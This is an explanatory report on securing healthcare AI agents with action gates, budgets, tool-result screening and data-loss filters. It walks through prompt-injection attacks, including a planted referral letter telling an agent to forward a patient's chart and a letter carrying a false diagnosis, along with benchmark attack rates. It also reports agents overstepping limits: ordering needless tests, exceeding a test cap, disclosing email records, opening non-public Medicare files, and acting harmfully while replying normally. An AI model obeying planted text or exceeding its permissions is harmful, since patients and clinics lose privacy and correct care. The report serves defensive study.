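# Runtime controls for healthcare AI agents: action gates, budgets and screening of tool results

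## What is a healthcare AI agent, and where can its actions be checked?

A healthcare AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop to carry out a task for a clinic, a hospital or an insurer. At each turn the model chooses a tool, the software calls it, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The tools are ordinary software functions that might fetch a patient's chart, submit a claim to an insurer or send a patient a message.

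*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, sorts an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent. An agent with execution tools can file a false claim or send a chart to a stranger, possibly with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot with no tools can at worst produce a bad answer. The survey describes a general trade-off in which giving an agent more freedom to read and act also gives attackers more openings.

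Three kinds of control can act while an agent runs. An action gate is code outside the model that allows, changes, holds for approval or blocks each tool call before it runs. A budget, also enforced outside the model, limits things like steps taken, money spent, patients involved or messages sent. Tool-result screening checks, cleans or labels what a tool returns before the model reads it.

This report uses some terms from American healthcare. The electronic health record (EHR) is the system that holds a patient's chart. FHIR is the standard web interface that other software uses to read and write health records. Protected health information (PHI) is identifiable health data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Prior authorization is an insurer's advance approval to pay for a drug or procedure. Someone has to compare the insurer's criteria with the patient's record, which is slow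 work and an obvious job for an agent.

### Products in use in 2026

OpenAI for Healthcare and Claude for Healthcare launched in January 2026, and Amazon Connect Health followed early that year, according to the American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026). Epic builds its own AI assistants into its electronic health record (EHR). It holds 43.7% of the acute-care EHR market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

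Much of this software reads the record and drafts something for a person to finish. Epic's *Real results right now* (2026) describes Art, an assistant that listens during a visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues orders. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, uses Art to draft notes to patients about their test results, and clinicians then review and edit the notes. For insurers, Anthropic says Claude can pull the coverage requirements, check them against patient records and propose a decision.

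A few products also take actions. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs* list a generally available agent that verifies a caller's identity and another, still in preview, that books and cancels appointments. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) reports "autonomous agents" at Advocate Health that handle inpatient pharmacy and infusion chart preparation, though it does not specify what those agents may write to a chart. Epic also plans to let Penny, its billing assistant, submit appeals against denied claims independently, within guardrails that each organization sets. Agent Factory, the platform behind the Advocate agents, lets a hospital build an agent without writing code, so hospitals as well as vendors will decide what an agent may do. Fierce Healthcare reports that early adopters have the platform now and that it will be widely available in 2027.

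These are mostly the companies' own descriptions of their products. They show what is available but provide little evidence of how well the guardrails work.

### The loop, step by step

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI agent has three tools: `read_chart`, `file_claim` and `send_message`. Someone at another practice, or someone pretending to work there, uploads a referral letter through the clinic's portal, which files it in the patient's chart. A staff member asks the agent to process the referral.

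Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop for its Claude models. Applied to the clinic, it runs like this:

1. The clinic's software sends the model the staff member's request, together with the developer's standing instructions and a description of the three tools.
2. The model answers with a proposed tool call: the name `read_chart` and an argument, the patient's record number.
3. The clinic's software takes the name and the argument and runs the function against the EHR.
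4. The software adds the tool result (the chart, with the referral letter in it) to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model reads all of it and either proposes another call, perhaps `file_claim`, or writes its final answer, which ends the loop.

As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." This makes an action gate possible. Between steps 2 and 3, the clinic's own code holds the model's request before it has any effect. The code can refuse to carry out the request, whether the letter misled the model or the model made its own mistake.

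Tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, are an exception. Those calls have usually finished by the time the clinic's software receives the response, and a gate in that software cannot hold a call that has already run. The clinic can only decide whether to switch the tool on.

Step 4 also matters because each request contains the conversation so far. If the agent reads the letter on the first turn and sends a message on the ninth, the letter's text is normally still in the model's input.

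The loop offers four places for a check:

| Point in the loop | What passes there | Control that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Text entering | The user's request and anything attached to it | Login and access checks, input filters, data-loss prevention (software that finds sensitive data and blocks, masks or replaces it) |
| Proposed tool call | A function name and its arguments | Action gate, with a person's approval for some calls |
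| Returned result | Chart entries, letters, web pages | Tool-result screening |
| Final output | The answer to the user | Output filter or a clinician's review |

Budgets do not appear in the table because they apply to the whole loop. A counter outside the model tracks passes, dollars or patients, and the software stops calling tools when the count reaches the limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) lists runaway execution as a failure to test for and recommends enforceable limits to address it. In runaway execution, an agent repeats actions that disrupt services, run up costs or spread an error.

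In health informatics, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar layout in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. Their framework for a hospital system has four stages: access control with rate limits, input screening, an authorization gate on any tool call, and explicit approval by a clinician or administrator for high-impact actions such as changing a record or starting a referral. They base it on the literature and have not tested it in a trial. The framework follows a prompt from the user to the model and out again, but has no separate stage for tool results. This leaves a gap for the clinic, because the referral letter reaches the model as a tool result.

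The clinic's EHR and the claims system can each refuse a call that the gate let through. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so that a payment system enforces its own thresholds whatever the agent requests.

### One stream of text

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text supplied to it as instructions, overriding what the developer or user wanted. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. Goh and colleagues describe a user who tells a poorly secured hospital system to disregard its rules and list every patient with a particular diagnosis. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text somewhere the agent will read it, without interacting with the system. For a system connected to the EHR, Goh and colleagues point to imported clinical notes and external documents as possible sources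 of such text.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model might obey instructions in a letter. A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's rules, the staff member's request and the referral letter are all in that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism marks the first two as commands and the letter as only information. Training gives the model a tendency to give some parts of the text more weight, but it doesn't create a firm boundary between them.

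His title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can fix this properly because databases can treat commands and data differently. A parameterised query marks the input as data, so the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Developers can train a model to put instructions ahead of data, or wrap outside content in markers, and David C grants that such techniques make attacks harder. But they don't create a real separation inside the model, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

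His alternative is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing, and to put most of the design effort into safeguards that don't rely on a language model and that limit what the system can do. He bases this on how models work and doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. If he is right, a gate built from ordinary code matters more than screening returned results, because screening makes the model less likely to go wrong, while the gate limits the damage when it does.

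### Two versions of the letter

In version A, the referral letter contains an instruction, which the staff member did not request, to send the patient's chart to a new address. When the agent calls `read_chart`, the tool returns the letter with the rest of the record. The model may then propose a `send_message` call to the attacker's address with the chart attached.

In Version A, either screening or the action gate could stop the records from being forwarded. Screening might find the instruction in the letter, since a sentence telling the reader to forward records is odd in a referral. If screening misses it, the gate can still block the call with a simple rule about recipients, because the call contains an unknown address. A budget helps much less, because one message is well within any limit that would let the clinic function, though it would matter if the same letter turned up in five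 hundred charts.

In version B, the letter contains a false clinical statement, such as a diagnosis the patient does not have or a treatment the patient never received, but no instruction. The agent treats the statement as true and files an insurance claim based on it. The staff member wanted a claim filed, and the patient and insurer are the right ones. The clinic permits every tool call the agent makes, and each call has the form the clinic expects.

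This is in-task manipulation, in which planted content changes what the agent concludes within its proper task, without any forbidden action. Kim and colleagues list a similar attack, malicious data injection, separately from indirect prompt injection. Their examples are malicious software packages and attacker-supplied values for sensitive financial parameters. A screen that looks for instructions will find none in version B, and a gate that checks recipients and permissions will pass the claim. Catching the false statement requires comparing it with the rest of the chart, or at least recording that the claim depends on an outside document.

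### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quick way to tell whether an agent is dangerously configured. It draws on a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser and on the "lethal trifecta" of the developer Simon Willison. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
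- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

The reasoning is that a damaging injection needs all three in a chain: a way for the planted text to get in, access to something worth stealing or altering, and a way to act on it. According to Meta, an agent that needs all three in a single session should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable means of validation.

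The clinic agent has all three. The referral letter comes from outside (A), `read_chart` opens private records (B), and `file_claim` and `send_message` both send information outside the clinic (C).

The clinic can't give up B, because the agent needs it to do the job. Dropping A would mean accepting documents only from senders the clinic trusts. Healthcare differs here from Meta's running example of an email assistant, because outside documents are much of the reason to use the agent. In an Epic survey reported by Fierce Healthcare, 68% of users said that visit summaries that included notes from other organizations had brought up patient information they would not otherwise have found. AWS likewise built its patient summaries to take in discharge summaries and consultation notes as PDFs and images. A clinic should probably filter by sender, but a trusted practice can still have its account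 stolen or make a mistake.

That leaves C, where the agent keeps its tools but the clinic restricts what they can do. For instance, the clinic may allow messages only to addresses already on file, or require a person to approve the claim before it is sent. David C relays a stricter principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes a party's text should have its privileges reduced to that party's. A referring practice has no right to send messages in the clinic's name, so by this principle an agent that has just read the practice's letter should not have that right either. Applied literally, the principle would also block much legitimate referral work, which is one reason to inspect individual calls before removing the tool.

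All of this is aimed at version A. Meta states that the rule is not sufficient against an agent's own mistakes, or against what it calls lower-consequence outcomes of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. That ranking seems fair for an email assistant, but in a clinic misinformation can mean a wrong diagnosis in an insurance file or a wrong treatment history in front of the next doctor. In version B, the person asked to approve the claim would see a well-formed claim supported by a referral letter.

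## What goes wrong when medical agents err or are attacked?

The clinic and its two letters were invented, but researchers have measured how often real models fail at similar work, with and without someone trying hard to mislead them. Nearly all the measurements come from simulated systems, and some of the figures measure something narrower than they first appear to.

### Errors without an attacker

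In *PhysicianBench* (2026), Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues at Stanford built 100 tasks from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who reads the patient's chart and replies with advice. The charts are de-identified Stanford records with dates and values further altered. Each task runs on its own copy of a working FHIR server. When an agent places an order, it creates a record on that server that the grading software can check for.

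The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record for information such as diagnoses, lab results, medication orders and notes. Four create something in it: a medication order, an order for a test or referral, an appointment or a message. The last saves a file, usually the agent's written plan. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The researchers broke the tasks into 670 checkpoints to see where an agent went wrong.

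GPT-5.5, the best of the twelve models, fully completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with 31.7%, and the best open-source model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 18.7%. GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent, with an estimated 28% chance of completing a task on all three of three attempts. The newest of these models came out in April 2026, so current models may well do better.

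Averaged over the models, about half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning. Actions and documentation each accounted for just under a fifth, and data retrieval for the remaining eighth. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that their mistakes were typically omissions of a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning from a broadly correct answer. Neither model often reached a plainly wrong conclusion. When an action failed, it was usually because the agent described the correct order in its note but never created it in the record.

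An action gate can't catch that last error, because the model proposes no call for it to inspect. The next doctor reads in the note that the agent has referred the patient to cardiology, but cardiology has no referral. Catching the error requires a check at the end of the task that compares the note with the orders that exist.

In one published failure, Claude Opus 4.6 made several errors in a single run, even though nobody had tampered with the patient's chart. The agent had to review treatment for a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands were underactive because of a problem with the hormonal signals from her pituitary. It retrieved the relevant records but misread one raised lab value as evidence of disease in the adrenal glands themselves. It then recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that she did not need and that can raise blood pressure and cause fluid overload. Its plan also included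 an urgent cardiology referral that it never ordered.

In that case the mistake stayed in a written plan. If the agent had used its medication tool, the mistake would have become an order in the chart, where a nurse or pharmacist might act on it and the next agent would read it as part of the patient's history. None of the benchmark's 14 tools can cancel or amend an order, so an agent that noticed its mistake could not have undone it. Liu and colleagues don't give separate rates for wrong and missing orders, so a hospital can't use their results to estimate how much harm a gate on orders would prevent.

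### Injected medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) reported a 94.4% success rate for deliberate attacks in an early study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*). They simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a model, using 12 clinical scenarios and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Half were controls. In the other 108, software added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment, promoting an unsafe option. An attack succeeded if the model then recommended that option.

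The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of the 108 controls. The OpenAI and Google models gave it every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations and refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. In 69.4% of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice was still there two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

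For the most dangerous recommendations, the hidden text supplied invented research and guideline extracts. This resembles version B of the referral letter.

In October 2025 Lee and colleagues ran a small follow-up on the companies' leading models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario and five runs per model. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger models were therefore not immune, but fifteen runs of one scenario are too few to estimate a useful success rate.

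All six models have since had successors, so these numbers are best read as a record of older models. The study also tested advice rather than tool use. The models had no charts to read or orders to place, so an action gate would have had nothing to hold. Screening of tool results would also have missed the hidden text, because it arrived inside the patient's own message, as it might if a malicious browser extension altered what the patient typed. There was also no clinician between the model and the patient.

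### Attacks on a simulated hospital

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents more like the ones in this report. It simulates workplaces in 14 fields, including medicine. The medical agent works in a mock hospital, where it diagnoses patients, plans treatment and prepares bills. It has 22 tools for handling patients, test results, prescriptions and billing. After an attack, software checks the state of the simulated hospital to decide whether the attack worked, such as whether the agent placed an unnecessary order.

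The attacks are either direct or indirect, and the indirect ones can include tampering with the descriptions of the agent's tools. The table gives the medical results and the share of ordinary medical tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The framework is the software that runs the model in a loop.

| Framework | Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
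|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 47.2% | 71.1% | 66.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 60.4% | 86.1% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 48.2% | 43.1% | 68.4% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 30.4% | 91.0% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.9% | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% | 75.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.6% | 54.7% | 57.8% |
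| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.1% | 62.7% | 81.9% |

On the same framework, GPT-5.5 let through fewer than half as many indirect attacks as GPT-5.2 and completed far more of the ordinary tasks. This suggests that Chen and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conclude, from comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, that the newer model became much more useful while its security hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 also did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on indirect attacks, but Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, so the difference may be due to size as well as generation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also recent and was as capable as GPT-5.5 on ordinary tasks, but it had the highest attack rates in the table, so a recent release date does not guarantee better security.

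Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 71.1% to 43.1% but barely changed the rate for indirect attacks. A framework with a good record against malicious users may therefore not protect a clinic from attacks hidden in outside letters.

Success rates also vary widely by type of harm. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 37.5% of the time overall, but they got it to prescribe a needlessly expensive drug in 86.2% of cases and to order an unnecessary high-cost test in 84.6%. They never got it to order an absurd number of tests or reveal personal data unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues suggest that a doctor could defend each expensive choice on its own, so it doesn't look wrong, whereas thirty tests for one patient look wrong immediately.

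Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall indirect rate in the table for Claude Code, but it prescribed a drug to which the patient was allergic in 60% of the cases that tested for this. When the user asked for such a prescription without any attack technique, it complied in 66.7% of cases. Each percentage is based on roughly thirty cases, so both are imprecise. Ordinary code can catch this error by comparing the drug in a proposed order with the patient's allergy list before the order goes through. Needless prescriptions of expensive drugs are harder to catch, because a rule would have to specify when a cheaper drug was good enough.

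Two of the published cases bear directly on where to put a control:

- **An unnecessary colonoscopy.** An attacker tampered with the description of a test-ordering tool so that it contained a fake hospital policy. The agent, running GPT-5.4, correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids and also ordered a colonoscopy and a pelvic MRI that the patient did not need. Screening of tool results would have missed the fake policy, because a tool's description reaches the model before any tool has run. A gate that checked only whether the agent may order tests would have passed both orders.
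- **Thirty-four tests for one patient.** The developer's instructions told an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to order fewer than ten tests per patient. A malicious user persuaded it to order 34. The limit existed only as text for the model to read. A counter outside the model would have stopped the agent after the ninth test, whatever the user had told it.

An automated attacker refined each attack for up to ten rounds against an agent running GPT-5.1, and the benchmark kept attacks that worked on that agent. The attack rates in the table therefore show how well proven attacks carry over to other models. The rates would presumably be lower for a random malicious letter and probably higher for an attacker who could practise on the clinic's own agent.

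The success rate also depends on the route of attack. Across all 14 fields, content planted in the environment, such as an email or a document, succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 22.2% of cases. Tampering with the agent's "skills", packaged instructions it loads for particular jobs, succeeded in 83.3%. The clinic's referral letter is an example of planted content, the less successful route. A clinic that installs a skill or tool from an outside supplier may be taking a larger risk than one that reads outside mail.

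### What a success rate counts

The results of a large public competition look reassuring by comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and tool use in several fields including healthcare, so these rates are not specific to medicine.

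The success rates from the competition and the simulated hospital have different denominators. Each hospital case is one polished attack, while the competition counts every try by anybody, including beginners and people still experimenting. To count as a success in the competition, an attempt also generally had to make the agent take the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Both features lower the competition's rate. However, participants could see the conversation they were breaking into and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and real attackers usually lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for a single turn. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns.

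A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring when attackers can easily make many attempts. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. If attempts were independent, 500 of them at 0.5% each would give about a 92% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide because real scenarios differ in difficulty. Still, a patient portal that accepts uploads from strangers gives an attacker many chances to try.

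Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found that a reported attack success rate can itself be badly wrong. Shaw, an independent researcher, audited the software behind one injection benchmark, which tests agents that handle email, files and a database. He then scored 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The original method counted 21.7% of the attacks as successful, while a stricter check counted 1.2%, or three runs.

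The original scorer checked only which tool the agent had used. Suppose the clinic's agent reads version A of the letter during a task that also includes messaging the patient. If it ignores the letter and messages the patient, it uses `send_message`, the same tool the attacker wanted it to use, so the original scorer marks this correct behaviour as a successful attack. The stricter check also examines the arguments and counts an attack as successful only if the message went to the attacker.

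The benchmark also failed to deliver most of its attacks. Its software planted the malicious text only when a description field matched one of four fixed phrases, and otherwise ran the test with no attack and no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, yet all of them counted as trials. After Shaw repaired the benchmark, the attack success rate for one open model was 0%, compared with a previously reported 62.8%, even though the model now read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases.

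This preprint covers a single benchmark, so it doesn't show that published attack rates are generally eighteen times too high. A buyer can still ask a vendor who quotes an attack rate whether the agent read the planted text and whether the scorer checked what the agent did with the tool. Shaw is also cautious about his own low numbers, because his attacks were fixed in advance and earlier research has repeatedly broken defences by tailoring attacks to them. He also calculates that 43 attacks are too few to tell a moderately better defence from a worse one.

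Even when an attack is delivered successfully, the agent may not read it. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that when injections failed, agents mostly ignored them and seldom refused them openly. It warns that a low attack success rate may only mean that an agent never read the planted text. In the tool-use tests, attacks succeeded 51.2% of the time when the planted text came at the end and 39.5% when it came at the start. A clinic's agent that skims the first page of a long letter might look safe in testing but behave differently when a doctor asks it to read the whole letter.

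Attack success rates can also understate harm. In the legal part of their platform, Chen and colleagues examined 81 direct attacks that GPT-5.2 was scored as resisting. In 22.2% of them, the agent had already taken harmful actions, such as sending an email or saving a filing, before it refused to continue. The benchmark counted these attacks as failures because the attacker's full goal was not met. Refusing after an email has been sent does little to help the person whose information was in it, and the same would be true of information from a patient's chart.

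The definition of harm matters most for version B, because a benchmark that checks for forbidden actions will pass an agent that files a false claim in the proper form. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which attacked a medical report generator, therefore built its own attack set and counted as harm any change to the report in the direction the attacker intended.

### Agents in live systems

Some failures have happened outside prepared benchmarks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes attacks on autonomous agents that had tools such as email. One agent disclosed 124 email records. The study did not concern healthcare, but an agent with access to patient charts could disclose them in the same way. A budget would help here, unlike in the single-letter case, because a cap on the records an agent may release in one task would have cut the disclosure to a fraction.

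*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing healthcare agents, draws on two more of these cases. In one, an outsider persuaded an agent to keep its rules in a shared online document linked from its memory. The outsider later edited the document, and the agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorized emails. In the other, an attacker took over an agent by changing a display name to impersonate someone else.

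Both attacks exploit trust that lasts beyond a single message. Screening the shared document once, while it was still harmless, would have found nothing. The clinic might face the same risk if its agent rereads a page of instructions every morning and a supplier can edit that page. The remedy for the impersonation is ordinary access control. The software checks the account's identity, so the model never has to judge from a name who is speaking.

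In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was not a healthcare agent, and no clinic or insurer had set it to work on patients' records. Gates and budgets on a hospital's own agents don't restrict outside agents like this one, so health portals also have to enforce their own permissions.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an injection attack on a clinical agent in real use. This may be partly because few products on sale act by themselves. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because the competition showed that an agent can carry out a harmful action and then give its user a normal answer. A clinic that doesn't record each tool call and its arguments would also struggle to confirm an attack it suspected.

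## Why does filtering patient data on the way in not control what the agent does?

A clinic can put a data-loss prevention (DLP) filter in front of a language model to keep names and record numbers from reaching the company that runs the model. This helps protect patients' privacy but does little about the failures in the previous section, because a model can misuse its tools without knowing whose chart it is reading.

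### How a filter finds and replaces identifiers

Microsoft's *Presidio* is an open-source toolkit for this job. One part, the analyzer, finds identifiers, and another, the anonymizer, changes them.

The analyzer finds phone numbers and email addresses with regular expressions, patterns that match text of a particular shape. For some numbers, such as credit card numbers, it can also run a checksum, a short calculation that most random digits fail. Names have no fixed shape, so the analyzer finds them with named-entity recognition, which uses a trained model to label words as people, places or organizations. Microsoft also lets developers add their own recognizers, which a clinic could use to find an insurer's member numbers.

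Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* can then delete the text the analyzer found, cover some of its characters, turn it into a code that is hard to reverse, or encrypt it so that someone with the key can recover it. By default it replaces the original with the type of identifier, so "Jane Doe" becomes `PERSON`.

With an agent, the filter has to cover tool results as well as what the user types. The clinic's staff member may write only "process this referral", while the names and numbers arrive in the chart that `read_chart` returns. If the filter misses an identifier, the agent sends it to the model's provider again with every later request, along with the rest of the conversation.

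### Accuracy on clinical notes

A filter's recall is the share of real identifiers that it finds, so a filter with low recall leaks patient data. Its precision is the share of its findings that are real identifiers, so a filter with low precision removes clinical text that the model needs.

Presidio's published results on clinical text are mixed. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, ran it on hospital discharge summaries with realistic fake identifiers. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, used it on intensive-care nursing notes to run a recognition model trained on clinical records. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested a similar mix of patterns and general name recognition, though not Presidio itself, on 100 notes from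 a children's cancer service.

| Study and notes | Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambare and colleagues, discharge summaries | Presidio | 91% | 61% |
| Zambare and colleagues, discharge summaries | BERT, a small language model, trained on similar notes | 99% | 99% |
| Burkin, nursing notes | Presidio with a clinical model, all recognizers on, plus patterns | 89.7% | 4.9% |
| Burkin, nursing notes | The same, with general recognizers off | 87.7% | 55.0% |
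| Burkin, nursing notes | Patterns and a local large language model | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Palacios and colleagues, cancer notes | Patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| Palacios and colleagues, cancer notes | Patterns and general name recognition | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| Palacios and colleagues, cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |

The studies count hits differently, so comparisons are safer within a study than between studies. Still, general-purpose recognizers had low precision in all three. With every recognizer on, about 19 in 20 of the items that Burkin's Presidio setup flagged were ordinary text. According to Palacios and colleagues, precision is low in medicine because general recognizers label drugs, diagnoses and body parts as names.

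Even a filter with 91% recall would leave about five identifiers in each discharge summary in Burkin's own test set, since the summaries contain about 59 each. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) also found that the F1 scores of three models, which combine precision and recall, fell by between 5% and 25% as notes got longer. An agent that reads whole charts will process many long notes.

Better filters exist, but each has a drawback. The BERT model was trained on 1,000 summaries from the same collection, and a hospital would need its own labelled notes to do the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran on Amazon's cloud under a HIPAA agreement, so the hospital had to send identifiers to an outside service to find them. Burkin's language model avoided this by running on a single workstation. Its most thorough setup found 98.9% of identifiers, but precision dropped to about 54%.

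Some identifiers are specific to one hospital. Staff at Texas Children's Hospital write "TCH" for the hospital and use four-digit pager numbers, and a model given only the standard HIPAA categories has no basis for removing either. Local identifiers made up 61 of the 211 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed. When Palacios and colleagues described the local categories in the prompt, the model caught 48 of the 61. The human annotators also missed some PHI. The language models flagged 414 items that were absent from the answer key, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them agreed that all were PHI.

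A working clinic has an advantage over these studies because its software already holds the patient's name, birth date and member number in structured fields, and can search the notes for those exact strings. Burkin's toolkit includes a detector of this kind, but he could not test it because the research notes came without structured records. A clinic might therefore detect the patient's own details better than the table suggests. It would still need general detection for other people's details in the notes, such as a phone number left by the patient's daughter.

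### Version A with a perfect filter

Suppose the clinic's filter works perfectly and removes the patient's name, birth date and record number from the letter and the chart. The planted instruction to send the chart to a new address still reaches the model intact, because it contains no PHI. The attacker's address also gets through, because it isn't the patient's.

The model may then propose a `send_message` call with the open chart attached, which it can do without the patient's name. The clinic's software fetches the original file using the agent's valid access, and the attacker receives the chart with every identifier included.

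The filter would help if the model pasted the text it had read into the message, because the attacker would then get a chart with no name on it. Presidio can flag any email address, so a filter that hid them all might break the attack by accident by removing the attacker's address. However, it would also hide the addresses that honest practices put in their letters, and an attacker could probably get round it by spelling the address out in words.

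Version B also passes the filter, because a false diagnosis is not an identifier. Filtering can make the false statement harder to trace, since de-identification often removes doctors' names as well as patients'. *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of real clinical notes with substitute identifiers, replaces both. If the clinic's filter does the same, the text the model receives no longer shows which doctor made the diagnosis, and a reviewer has to check the original letter.

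Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that data loss prevention (DLP) inspects content in transit and cannot tell whether anyone authorized the plan that produced it. Such a filter checks whether text contains sensitive data, but whether the agent should send a message, file a claim or order a drug depends on the recipient, the task and the facts.

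The table compares DLP with the three runtime controls.

| Control | What it protects | Against whom or what | Direction | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-side DLP | Confidentiality of identifiers | The model's provider and anyone who gets into its stored data | Into the model | Before each request to the model | Planted instructions, false statements and everything the agent does afterwards |
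| Action gate | Confidentiality, and also the correctness of records, payments and care | Outside attackers, malicious users and the model's own mistakes | From the model to its tools | After the model proposes a call and before the call runs | A well-formed call based on a false fact, or a needed call that the model never proposes |
| Budget | Money, services and the number of patients one fault can affect | Runaway loops and attacks that need many actions | Mostly from the model to its tools | At each step, against a running total | A single harmful call within the limit |
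| Tool-result screening | The model's reasoning, and through it records, money and care | People who plant text in letters, web pages or charts | From tools into the model | After a tool returns and before the model reads the result | Attacks in the user's own message or a tool's description, and believable false statements |

DLP and tool-result screening are easy to confuse because they can run on the same letter at the same point in the loop. DLP looks for the patient's details, while screening looks for signs that someone is trying to manipulate the model. A vendor that says its product "filters everything the model reads" may offer only one of these.

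### When the agent needs the real number

DLP can also stop an agent from doing its job. To file a claim, the agent must give the insurer the patient's member number. If the filter has replaced that number with `MEMBER_ID`, the model can submit the label, leave the field blank or make up a number, and all three produce a bad claim. An imprecise filter can also interfere by hiding a drug name that the insurer's criteria mention.

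The usual repair is to give the model a stand-in token and let trusted code swap the real value back in. In the clinic it would work like this:

1. The clinic's software reads the chart, replaces the member number with `MEMBER_1`, and stores the pair in a table that the model cannot read.
2. The model reads the chart and proposes a `file_claim` call with `MEMBER_1` as the member number.
3. The action gate checks the proposed call.
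4. If the gate approves it, trusted code looks up `MEMBER_1`, puts the real number into the claim and sends it to the insurer.
5. The insurer's reply goes through the same replacement before the model reads it, in case it repeats the number.

Xia and Park (2026) tested this approach in *SlotGuard* with four models on 200 office and software tasks. With the original text, the models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks. With ordinary redaction, every model completed 2.5%. Simple typed placeholders raised this to 20.5% to 38.5%, even though the software could restore the real values. With SlotGuard's more detailed placeholders, the models completed 89.5% to 100%.

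The stand-ins worked better because they kept some of the original's form. The stand-in for a file path still looked like a path and usually kept the file extension. The stand-in for a password was a fake password in the right format, whereas a bare label can lead a model to treat the password as missing. The tasks were constructed and involved file paths and login details, not medical data, so the percentages may not carry over to claims. However, a model could plausibly make the same mistake if it gets a label in place of a ten-digit member number.

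SHIELD disguises a patient's dates by moving them all by the same number of days, which keeps the gaps between events correct. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) uses a reversible shift, so if the model schedules a follow-up two weeks after the stand-in date of an operation, the software can convert the answer to two weeks after the real date. Shifting dates fails when the actual calendar matters. For example, a patient whose insurance began on 1 January might appear to have had the operation before the cover started.

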